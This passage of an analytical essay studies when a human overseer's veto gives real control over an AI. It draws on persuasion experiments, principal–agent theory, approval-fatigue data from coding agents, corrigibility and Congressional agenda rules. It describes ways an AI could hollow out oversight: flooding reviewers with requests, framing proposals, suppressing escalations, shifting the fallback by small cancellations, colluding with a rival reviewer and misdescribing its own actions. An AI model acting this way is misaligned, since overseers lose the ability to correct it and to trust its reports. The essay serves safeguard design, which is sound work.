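| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The baseline for these effects is a conversation about a non-political topic. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

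The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Persuasion increased with the number of claims, whether or not the claims were true. Whether participants felt a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false. A long, detailed justification may therefore make an overseer more convinced without making them better informed.

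The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading is less reassuring for oversight than for lasting changes in voters' opinions, because an overseer may only need to be convinced for as long as it takes to approve a request.

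### Do these results apply to trained overseers?

The participants in these experiments were mostly online volunteers and shoppers. They had little reason to check what they read, and a wrong answer had almost no consequences for them. A trained overseer would probably know more about the subject. She could demand the original data, consult a colleague or wait a day, and she might be held responsible for a bad approval.

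Knowledge seems to protect people from influence a little. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about an issue and 7.0 points among people who knew less. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people less familiar with the topic, but they didn't find the same pattern for summaries stressing harms. Both comparisons are between members of the public, so they don't measure how much professional expertise protects against influence.

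Some features of an overseer's job could make her easier to influence. She may know about a plan only from the AI that proposed it, whereas a voter hears about immigration from many sources. She may also talk to the same AI every day, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would keep its influence from fading. Knowing she is talking to an AI may not protect her, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

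The best evidence about professionals comes from a framing experiment that didn't involve AI. In 1982, Barbara McNeil, Amos Tversky and colleagues asked doctors, patients and business students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation carried less immediate risk but gave worse long-term survival. Overall, 18 percent chose radiation when they read the chances of surviving, and 44 percent when they read the same figures as chances of dying. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients.

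That result makes it hard to assume that training protects overseers from being swayed by wording. It doesn't show how they would respond to a long conversation or a misleading choice of evidence, particularly if they could check the AI's claims. To test this directly, researchers could give professional reviewers real requests whose quality the researchers already knew, randomly vary how an AI presented them, and compare how many bad requests the reviewers approved under each presentation.

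## When does a formal veto amount to real control?

The overseer can use her veto well only if she knows what a plan would do. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They point out that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate it, and that those executives often rubber-stamp projects from the company's divisions. Their theory is about firms, so applying it to an AI and its overseer is an inference.

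### When the AI knows more than the overseer

In the model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, which all look alike until somebody investigates. At least one project is so bad that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick at random. The superior and the subordinate each learn either everything about the projects or nothing.

If the superior is informed, she picks her favourite option. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because on average his choice is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

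Suppose the laboratory's overseer is informed in 10 percent of cases and the AI in 90 percent, independently of each other:

| | AI informed | AI uninformed |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer informed | Her choice, 9% | Her choice, 1% |
| Overseer uninformed | The AI's choice, 81% | No project, 9% |

The AI's choice prevails in 81 percent of cases and the overseer's in 10 percent, although she has the final say in every case. Her formal authority matters only in the 9 percent of cases where both are informed, because only then could she overrule a recommendation.

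Suppose the overseer's favourite project is worth 100 to her and the AI's favourite is worth 50 to her on average. She is informed about the projects 10% of the time and the AI is informed 90% of the time, independently of her. If she can overrule the AI, she expects 0.10 × 100 + 0.81 × 50 = 50.5, where 0.81 is the chance that only the AI is informed. If the AI has the final say, she expects 0.90 × 50 + 0.01 × 100 = 46, where 0.01 is the chance that only she is informed. The right to overrule is therefore worth only 4.5 to her. If she were informed half the time, it would be worth 22.5.

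These figures depend on the AI's proposals being good for her on average. If they were worse on average than doing nothing, she should refuse any she hadn't examined. Aghion and Tirole also note that an uninformed superior can sometimes get information by withholding approval until the subordinate provides checkable evidence that the project won't harm her.

Trust makes her less likely to investigate. In the model, she gains (1 − αe)B by becoming informed, where B is the value of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she gets on average from the AI's favourite, and e is the chance that the AI is informed. With the numbers above, she gains 55, but if α rises from 0.5 to 0.9, she gains only 19. She can therefore reasonably check less as the AI's aims get closer to hers, but checking less leaves her more exposed if she has overestimated how close they are.

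The overseer's right to overrule the AI can also reduce what she learns, because it may give the AI a reason not to help her investigate. When she is uninformed, the AI gets its own favourite option 90 percent of the time. It benefits from her becoming informed only if her favourite is worth more than 90 percent as much to it as its own. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate with the final say has no such reason to withhold information, since the superior can't use it to overrule him.

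### Too many requests

An AI can keep an overseer uninformed without hiding anything, just by asking about more things. Suppose she has time to examine 20 requests a day, and five of the requests she receives are ones she would refuse if she examined them. If she chooses at random which to examine, the chance that all five escape depends on how many requests the AI sends:

| Requests a day | Share she can examine | Chance that all five escape |
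|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 40 | 50% | 2% |
| 100 | 20% | 32% |
| 200 | 10% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90% |

An AI can also control the agenda through the number of requests it sends. Instead of withholding a question from the overseer, it can flood her with so many others that she probably won't look at that one, and the log will still show that she approved it. The AI may not intend this, since a developer could produce the same flood by penalising missed escalations but not needless ones.

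She could do better by examining the riskiest requests first. But if she relies on the AI's own summaries to decide which ones look risky, the AI influences which 20 she reads.

The result also depends on what happens to the 180 requests she doesn't examine. If they go ahead, the AI gets most of what it asked for. If they fail, she blocks the five bad ones but also about 175 good ones. The laboratory might not tolerate that for long, which is again the problem of the bad reversion point.

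Time pressure has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates for less time when a project will soon lose its value. A subordinate might therefore delay proposing a project she would dislike. They add that a late proposal could make her suspicious, although they don't work out the result formally.

Aghion and Tirole argue that firms should let superiors be somewhat overloaded, because subordinates show more initiative when their superiors are less likely to overrule them. That benefit may not carry over to an AI, whose developers can train it to work hard however often the overseer overrules it.

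Overload can also make the overseer less careful with the requests she does examine. Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a guard that decides which of 125 deliberately difficult coding actions to send to a reviewer. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 she sees. Each further request makes her two percentage points less reliable, until she catches only 20 percent. Of the dangerous actions, 57 percent got through when the guard sent her everything, but only 42 percent got through when it sent her 64 percent of all the actions.

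An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the guard sent 88 percent of the harmless actions to the simulated reviewer, she approved the malicious one 40 percent of the time. When the guard sent her 26 percent, she always caught the malicious action, although the attacker could still succeed by adding enough harmless ones. Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer tires rather than measuring it in people, so the simulation shows only what fatigue could do.

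In Anthropic's study, paid testers caught about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Some of the drop could reflect differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click. But testers missed about 83 percent even early in a session, so a lighter workload alone would not have made them reliable.

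### What people do when software asks

Anthropic once reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, and by August 2026 its figure was 97 percent.

Many users avoid permission prompts. In the August figures, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with them turned off. New users give Claude Code full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the share rises to more than 40 percent as users gain experience.

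Experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, so some of them may have switched from checking each action to watching the work as a whole. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this pattern as a change in the form of oversight rather than its disappearance. It also reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both regard "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, because people who get used to confirmation prompts start approving actions without scrutiny.

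*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, including some of the same cases, users approved a prompt that didn't tell them what would happen to their files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any instructions. An overseer who reads such a request carefully is still uninformed in Aghion and Tirole's sense. The reports can't be used to estimate how often approval fails, because they cover only cases where files were damaged.

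*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

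Approving is probably also easier than refusing in most permission systems. It takes one click and lets the work continue, while refusing may leave the overseer to find another way of doing the job. According to the report, the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so the figures for Claude Code may not apply to an overseer who has to answer for her decisions.

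### Why a high approval rate is hard to interpret

People can approve the same action at very different rates depending on how a system requests approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the task. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it.

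One group had to approve or refuse every action. In another, a model let eight actions go ahead and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. In the last group, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and then decided on any actions that fell under "ask". The table shows how often participants approved the excessive actions when asked:

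| | Decided every action | Model decided what to ask | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven excessive actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote a "never" rule didn't see the later request, so the third group's approvals may come from its more permissive members. This selection effect can't explain the whole difference. Of the 35 people in that group, 31 had to decide about the lounge pass and 19 approved it. Even if the other four had also seen the request and refused, the approval rate would have been 54 percent.

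Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so an overseer's confidence in her veto is weak evidence that it works. Participants who answered the most prompts approved the fewest excessive actions, which goes against the idea that fewer questions always get more careful answers. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The study was also small, nothing real was at stake, and Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that wrote rules, so assignment wasn't fully random.

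Even with a single design, the approval rate doesn't reveal how good the requests are. Suppose a careful overseer and an inattentive one each receive 1,000 requests. The careful one refuses every bad request, while the inattentive one refuses 3 percent at random:

| | Careful overseer | Inattentive overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests received | 30 | 200 |
| Bad requests refused | 30 | 6 |
| Good requests refused | 0 | 24 |
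| Bad requests approved | 0 | 194 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

An overseer may rarely use her veto because the AI sends her only what it expects her to accept. Aghion and Tirole warn that anyone who measures real authority by how often superiors overrule subordinates must correct for this self-censorship.

In Anthropic's data, users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. They are willing to say no, which suggests that the 97 percent approval rate doesn't only reflect good proposals. But a plan gives a user more to disagree with than a single command does, and a user who has already corrected the plan may have little reason to refuse the commands that follow from it. A more direct test is to plant requests already known to be good or bad. With enough of these, a careful overseer would refuse all the bad ones, and an inattentive overseer would refuse about 3 percent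 of them.

### Measuring who can decide

An auditor could ask which people have the power to settle a decision, instead of counting refusals. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) takes this approach, using ideas from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if its members can get an option they all prefer, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if removing any one member would take away that power.

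Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. They also describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. The table applies these to Ann, Bea and Cara, who normally decide by majority vote:

| | Minimal decisive coalitions |
|---|---|
| The original panel | Ann and Bea; Ann and Cara; Bea and Cara |
| *Human disenfranchisement*: Bea and Cara leave the panel | Ann |
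| *AI enfranchisement*: the AI joins the panel, and three of four must agree | Ann, Bea and Cara; Ann, Bea and the AI; Ann, Cara and the AI; Bea, Cara and the AI |
| *AI agenda control*: the AI chooses what the panel votes on | Ann and Bea; Ann and Cara; Bea and Cara |

The table clearly shows human disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement, but not AI agenda control, because its last row is the same as its first. When the AI led the panel from plan z to plan w in three votes, two of the three women could still decide every vote. The panel would have complied throughout with a rule requiring humans in every decisive coalition.

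An auditor could detect the AI's influence by considering every feasible option, not only those that come to a vote. Ann, Bea and Cara all prefer z to w, but if only the AI can make proposals, they can't restore z without the AI. To see this, the auditor has to know that z was available and that only the AI could propose it. If the AI never mentioned z, somebody would have to discover it independently.

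Moon and Boudreaux recommend developing benchmarks that go beyond counting decision-makers and measure when AI systems shape which alternatives reach people.

In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI, how much time they have to decide, and how far the AI's authority extends. The override rate has the same weakness as the approval rate. The time available is more useful for detecting overload, because a laboratory can compare the number of requests with the number its overseer can examine in that time, without knowing whether any request is good.

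Their model also has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. By that description, a panel reduced to Ann alone would have reached that state even though a human was in charge. Auditors would therefore need to check who is in the coalition as well as how many coalitions remain.

### Is an AI that obeys every veto corrigible?

AI safety researchers call a system *corrigible* if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), proposed four conditions:

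- The system tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down.
- It doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells them about the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it changes itself or creates new systems.

An AI that drops every plan the overseer refuses appears to satisfy the first condition, at least for the plans she sees. The other conditions are harder to satisfy. If the AI classes a budget share as routine because it expects her to refuse that share, it is keeping her from using her veto, which looks like manipulation even if its reports are entirely true. Asking for 70 percent when it knows she would prefer 50 is a less clear case, because she can see the request and refuse it.

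The condition that a corrigible AI should report broken safety measures seems to apply when an overseer receives more requests than she can review. If she can examine only 20 of 200 requests, her approval no longer works as a check on most of them, and the AI should tell her so. This extends the original condition, which concerned measures such as shutdown buttons.

The AI could also leave her veto intact while making it less useful. After it cancelled the small processor reservations, she could still refuse the contract that followed, but she could no longer return to the share she wanted. This seems to violate the condition that the system preserve people's ability to correct it.

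Obeying every veto is therefore not enough to make an AI corrigible. An AI can select questions for its overseer and still satisfy the four conditions if it selects them as she would want and doesn't hide what it left out. The difficult case is an AI that would accept any correction but doesn't realise it is leaving out things she cares about, so she never gets the chance to correct it.

Soares and colleagues examined a design that would make an AI indifferent to whether people press its shutdown button. Such an AI would have no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, but also no reason to share information that would lead them to press it.

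Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI can narrow people's options over time even if it follows their intentions and doesn't seek power. They think developers should make preserving human agency a separate goal, because an AI's recommendations can change what people intend. They support this with simulations in which an AI changed people's values drastically, even though its influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulated environments were simple, so the results show that the problem is possible but not how common it would be. The results still suggest that an overseer's approval is weak evidence of her control if the AI has gradually shaped what she approves of.

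### Human staff filter too

Senior officials depend on staff to choose what reaches them, and we don't usually conclude that the staff are in charge. The US Supreme Court receives thousands of petitions a year and hears fewer than a hundred cases. Since 1972, most of the justices have shared a "cert pool", in which one law clerk reads each petition and writes a memo for all the participating justices, with a recommendation on whether to hear the case. The justices discuss only the petitions that make a shortlist and deny the rest.

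The justices can bypass this filter in several ways. Any of them can add a petition to the shortlist, and only four of the nine need to agree to hear a case. They can read the petition itself, and some justices have stayed out of the pool and relied on their own clerks.

The political scientists Ryan Black and Christina Boyd studied pool memos preserved in a former justice's papers. Their work suggests that clerks' recommendations have some influence, which depends partly on how close a justice is ideologically to the clerk's employer. Agreement alone would be weaker evidence of influence, because clerks and justices may both be responding to the merits of the same petition.

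An organisation can also filter options without anyone trying to influence the result. Thomas Hammond argued in *Agenda Control, Organizational Structure, and Bureaucratic Politics* (1986) that an organisation's structure works like an agenda, because it determines which options people compare at lower levels and which reach the top.

Suppose the laboratory has four plans for replacing a storage system, and the overseer ranks them A, B, C, D. Two deputies each compare a different pair of plans and send her the one they prefer. One deputy, Dan, ranks the plans B, A, C, D. If he compares A with B, he sends her B. The other deputy sends C or D, so she chooses B. If Dan instead compares A with C, he sends A and she chooses it. Whether she gets her favourite plan depends on how the plans are divided between the deputies, even though everyone's preferences stay the same and she chooses freely between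 the plans that reach her.

Without the AI, the overseer would still get a filtered view, because she would depend on the laboratory's staff and on how it divides their work. The objection is right that she can have control even when her information is filtered, but AI filters may differ from human ones in scale, in how much their mistakes overlap, and in how easily people can inspect them.

Scale increases both the overseer's workload and the reach of an error. An AI that sent its overseer 200 requests a day would match the Supreme Court's yearly number of petitions in about a month. A clerk who misjudges petitions affects one court for a year or so, but a single model could filter questions for thousands of laboratories at once, and a mistake about what counts as routine would affect all of them.

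Shared training makes it harder to catch one AI's mistakes with another. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 10 percent chance of missing a serious problem. All three will miss it only 0.1 percent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes. Most real cases probably fall between these extremes. Human staff can share blind spots too, particularly if they attended the same few law schools. The Supreme Court's cert pool also replaces several readings of a petition with one.

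An AI's choices may be easier to inspect than a law clerk's. A laboratory can run the same model on thousands of past cases, change one detail at a time and see which questions it then omits, which nobody can do with a clerk. But a justice can question a clerk about an omission, and the clerk has a professional reputation to protect. An AI can also explain its choices, but its explanation may be wrong, as GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate descriptions of its own actions suggest. The laboratory would learn more by testing what the model leaves out than by asking it to explain itself, provided the test cases include the kinds of question the overseer would want to see.

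## Which rules limit an AI's agenda power, and at what cost?

A laboratory can limit what its AI gains from setting the agenda by changing the procedure, even if nobody knows the AI's goals. Each rule weakens some of the AI's four powers (gatekeeping, proposing, ordering and framing) but not others. Much of the evidence comes from the US Congress, so applying it to an AI is an inference.

### The right to amend

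If an overseer can replace the AI's proposed figure with her own, the AI loses its power over the proposal. But an AI that expects amendments may stop asking, just as legislative committees hold back bills they expect to be amended, so the right to amend needs a second rule specifying what the AI must ask.

Some agent software already allows amendments. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes LangChain's framework for building agents, which lets a reviewer approve, edit or reject each use of a tool. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who may change the details of an action or add information before the action goes ahead.

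An edit box helps an overseer only if she knows what to write in it. She can easily change a proposed 70 percent to 50. But if the AI sends her a 40-step plan for moving the laboratory's data, changing one step may break the next ten, so in practice she can only approve or reject the whole plan. She could instead demand another option and say what kind she wants, such as the cheapest plan that keeps the backups running. If she lets the AI choose the extra options, it could offer ones close to its original 70 percent, such as 72 and 75.

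In Congress, a formal right to amend can be of little use. *Could the Modern Senate Manage an Open-Amendment Process?* (Madonna and Kosar, 2018) describes "filling the tree", in which the Senate majority leader blocks unwelcome amendments by filling the available slots with his own. If a request form had room for three alternatives, an AI could do the same by filling in all three itself.

The House usually decides bill by bill which amendments members may offer. Bloomberg Government's *Influence Shrinks as House Limits Members' Power to Change Bills* reports that the last fully open rule dates from 2014. House leaders say closed rules are partly explained by members sometimes submitting no amendments. Casey Burgat, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the closed rules themselves discourage members from submitting any. An overseer might likewise stop editing requests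 if her edits rarely had an effect, and a log with few edits would then make her look satisfied.

House leaders also had a practical reason for closing the rules, since opponents had used amendments to delay bills. A panel of overseers could face similar delays even if nobody intended them. For each of the four plans that Ann, Bea and Cara considered, a majority prefers one of the others, so a panel that could amend freely might never finish. Someone has to end the voting, and whoever does so gains some control over the result.

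### Menus and limits

An AI may offer the overseer a choice even if no rule requires it to. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the person with the veto will accept and can offer her a menu instead of a single proposal.

Suppose a refusal leaves the project with nothing, the AI wants 80 percent, and the overseer's ideal is equally likely to be any figure from 0 to 80 percent. Suppose also that missing its target by twice as much is four times as bad for the AI. Its best single request is about 53 percent. The overseer refuses this request a third of the time, and the average share is about 36 percent. If the AI instead lets her pick any share from 0 to 80 percent, she always gets her ideal, and the average share rises to 40 percent. The AI prefers this menu to any single request because it avoids refusals.

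This protection lasts only while the AI is uncertain about the overseer's ideal point. If the AI knows it, the model reduces to Romer and Rosenthal's, and she gets one proposal. Kartik and colleagues also find that the menu tends to shrink when her ideal point is more likely to be close to the proposer's, because a veto is then less of a worry. Even an uncertain AI may not need to offer a menu if it can keep making proposals. Ali and colleagues show that repeated proposals can, in some stable outcomes, get the proposer as much as it could have got by committing in advance. A laboratory that wants its overseer to have a menu should therefore require the AI to offer one.

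The laboratory can also reverse the arrangement and let the AI choose within limits that the overseer sets. This makes sense when the AI knows more than she does. Take the earlier case in which the best share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, only the AI knows it, and the AI always wants a fixed number of points more. The table shows how far the final share is from the best one on average:

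| | AI wants 10 points more | AI wants 30 points more |
|---|---|---|
| She decides without the AI's help | 25 | 25 |
| She decides after the AI's most informative credible report | 14.5 | 25 |
| The AI decides freely | 9.5 | 25.5 |
| The AI decides, up to the best cap | 9 (cap of 90) | 21 (cap of 70) |

In both columns, the overseer does best by setting a cap and not asking for advice. The cap should be lower when the AI's aims are further from hers. This fits the principle, which Kartik and colleagues trace to the economist Bengt Holmström, that people should give more discretion to an agent whose aims are closer to theirs. When the AI writes the menu, the principle reverses, and the overseer gets less choice when the AI's aims are closer to hers.

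Under the cap, a project that deserves 90 percent gets only 70. The cap also fails if it applies to each decision separately. The AI that cancelled processor reservations never made a large cancellation, so only a limit on the total over a month or a quarter would have stopped it.

### A default that she can restore

Oregon's safety net showed that a take-it-or-leave-it proposal is less threatening when the fallback is tolerable. But an AI that acts between questions can gradually make the fallback worse, so the laboratory has to specify the date whose conditions serve as the fallback and keep the ability to restore them.

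Bengio and colleagues describe two ideas for reversing an AI agent's actions. A risk framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI calls for mandatory "undo" and immediate rollback. Google Cloud recommends "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. With an undo stack, the overseer could reverse two weeks of small cancellations in a single step.

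Software can't recover processors that other customers have already taken. The laboratory might have to pay the supplier for a right to rebook them, and the setter model can be used to estimate what that right is worth. If the right cuts the overseer's cost of restoring the old share from the equivalent of 10 percentage points to 2, the AI can get only 52 percent instead of 60, so she benefits even if she never uses the right.

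A secure default also preserves old mistakes, and an approved change can become the next default. The laboratory could make each approval expire after three months, so that the share returns to its original level unless she renews it. This would prevent one generous decision from becoming permanent, but it would also give her more questions to answer.

### Lists and sequences that people write

People can limit an AI's gatekeeping by listing the matters it must escalate. Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which Bengio and colleagues quote, names four triggers for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries.

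If the AI judges what counts as high-stakes, it still controls which questions reach the overseer. A trigger that other software can check, such as any deletion of data or any share above 60 percent, takes that judgement away from the AI. But it also shows the AI how far it can go without asking. An AI that wants a share of 80 percent will set it at 60 and ask nothing, and the overseer loses 10 points. Lowering the trigger to 52 percent would cut her loss to 2 points, but she would have to answer questions about many more projects.

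A list of what an AI must escalate also gives agenda power to the people who write it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few people now make most of the important choices in AI development, and that those affected should have a say at each stage. On that view, project leaders should help write the list for their laboratory's AI.

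People can also fix the order of questions. In 1979 the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle answered McKelvey's theorem by having voters decide one issue at a time. As the short summary *Shepsle, K. (1979), Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (2016) explains, each vote then ends at the median voter's ideal position on that issue, so there is only one possible outcome.

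Ann wanted a share of 30 percent, with people checking 30 percent of runs. Bea wanted a share of 70 percent with 30 percent checked, and Cara wanted a share of 30 percent with 70 percent checked. If they voted on each issue separately and could choose any figure, they would settle on a share of 30 percent with 30 percent checked, whichever issue came first. The AI couldn't lead them to its own plan, a share of 80 percent with no checks.

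The result is stable and matches Ann's ideal exactly, but Bea and Cara each end up 40 points from theirs, further than under the plan they started with. Bea would even have preferred the AI's plan. Separate votes also prevent panel members from trading a concession on one issue for one on the other.

### Forcing a matter onto the agenda

Gatekeeping matters less if others can bring up what the gatekeeper blocks, as members of the House of Representatives can with a discharge petition. The Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026) sets out the steps. The bill must have been in committee for at least 30 legislative days, and 218 members, a majority of the House, must sign the petition publicly. After seven more legislative days, any signer can announce a motion to discharge the committee. The Speaker must schedule the motion within two legislative days, and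 the House votes on it after 20 minutes of debate.

The procedure is slow and difficult by design, and members rarely succeeded with it until recently. Fewer than 4 percent of petitions since 1935 have reached 218 signatures, but eight of the 23 in the current Congress have, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership*. Axios' *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker* (2026) had counted eight by May, a record for one Congress, and Roll Call's *Veterans benefit bill gets 218 signatures on discharge petition* (2026) reported another in September.

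By May, only one of the eight petitions had led to a law, the Epstein Files Transparency Act. Several other bills had passed the House but stalled in the Senate. Shepsle and Weingast observed in the 1980s that bills forced out of committee almost never become law, and this record calls for only a slight revision of that view.

Counting forced votes also understates what the petitions achieve, because party leaders may give way once they see that they would lose. In the previous Congress, two petitions reached 218 signatures, one on tax relief after disasters and one on Social Security benefits. The House passed both bills without using the discharge procedure, and both became law.

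The majority's leaders can also resist a discharge petition. They rely on the Rules Committee to set the terms of debate, and the Congressional Research Service explains that the committee can offer its own terms for the bill before the discharge motion comes up. When one petition sought to let new parents vote by proxy, the House set it aside in favour of a different arrangement. Speaker Mike Johnson also briefly floated making petitions harder to use, according to Axios. The leaders had some control over the rules of a procedure designed to bypass them, which is a good reason not to let an AI run the channel designed to bypass it.

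The laboratory could let any project leader put a question on the overseer's list. Requiring a majority would make little sense, because only one or two people may know about a particular omission. To prevent too many minor complaints, the laboratory could limit each leader to a few such questions a month. These rules don't help when only the AI knows that there is something to ask.

### Alarms and patrols

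*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) contrasts two ways for Congress to monitor government agencies, as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings, which is costly. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up a system for citizens and interest groups to monitor the agencies and report problems.

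McCubbins and Schwartz argued that relying on alarms is more efficient than patrolling, and that a Congress that seldom patrols has not necessarily given up on oversight. Their argument depends on how easily people can raise an alarm and whether anybody responds. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) later modelled how easily people can raise an alarm and showed that this affects how much usable information Congress receives. *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* (Bellodi) examined 13 million public comments on proposed regulations and found that members of Congress respond only selectively.

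Congress also does a great deal of patrolling, much of it without being prompted by a complaint. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do.

Alarms work well for the laboratory when an AI's decision hurts somebody who can see where the harm came from. A project leader who loses her processors will complain. But if the AI gives one project 80 percent of the processors instead of 50 and takes the difference equally from 20 others, each loses 1.5 percentage points and perhaps nobody will notice. The laboratory has to look for decisions like that itself.

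### The arithmetic of random audits

Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions in a year without asking, and reviewers examine 5 percent of them at random. If the overseer would have wanted to see k of those decisions, the chance that the audit includes at least one is about 1 − 0.95^k. The table gives the result for three sizes of audit:

| Decisions the AI should have escalated | 1% audited | 5% audited | 20% audited |
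|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 89% |
| 60 | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Random audits can therefore detect a habit of suppression but will probably miss a single act. If reviewers examine 500 decisions and find nothing wrong, they have good reason to think that the AI suppressed fewer than 60 questions overall, but it could easily have suppressed five.

The table's figures hold only if reviewers recognise every problem they see. The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught only 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. At that rate, a 5 percent audit would have about a 34 percent chance of detecting at least one of 60 suppressed matters, instead of 95 percent. Auditors with more time would probably do better, but the laboratory should measure that by planting known cases.

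The log must also be complete. If 30 of the 60 matters never appear in it, the chance of finding at least one falls to 79 percent even with perfect reviewers, and no audit of the log, however large, can find the missing 30. This is Bachrach and Baratz's problem again, since a question that nobody raised may leave no entry. Auditors can partly solve it by drawing their sample from something the AI doesn't write, such as the laboratory's list of projects, and asking what the AI should have raised about each one.

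Reviewing 500 decisions at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours. In the same time, the laboratory could review the 100 most expensive decisions and a random 400 of the rest. A reviewer would then be certain to see a suppressed matter among the 100 most expensive, while the chance of seeing any other would fall only from 5 to 4 percent. The laboratory should use its accounts to rank the decisions, rather than the AI's view of what is important.

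An audit may also discourage a calculating AI from acting alone. The laboratory's AI loses 30 points if it asks about the project's share, and the same 30 points plus any penalty if it is caught acting alone. With 5 percent of decisions audited, the penalty has to exceed 570 points to deter it, or 19 times what the AI stands to gain. With 20 percent audited, the penalty has to exceed only four times the gain. The laboratory could impose the larger penalty by taking away the AI's authority over about 20 later decisions of the same kind. The threat won't deter an AI that skips questions through poor judgement, but its developers can use the audit's findings to retrain it.

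### Rival agenda setters

A second AI can review far more than 5 percent of decisions. Bengio and colleagues describe IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, in which auxiliary agents monitor the main agent so that people don't have to rely on the main agent's self-reports. A laboratory could also let the second AI add questions to the overseer's list, propose other figures and dispute the wording of a request.

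Competition can help the overseer even if neither AI shares her aims, and she only has to pick the proposal she likes better. Suppose she wants 50, the reversion is 30, and two AIs each propose a figure. One wants 80 and the other wants 20. If the first proposes 70, the second can win with 31, which is slightly closer to 50. The first then does better with 68, and they keep moving closer until both propose 50.

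The rival's aims matter more than its independence. If the second AI wants 60, it proposes 60, and the first can't win with anything higher. If both want 80, they have no reason to compete, and the overseer gets 70 as before. Two AIs with different aims could also cooperate. If each cares mostly about a different project, they can leave each other's requests unchallenged, and the overseer will see two reviewers who agree.

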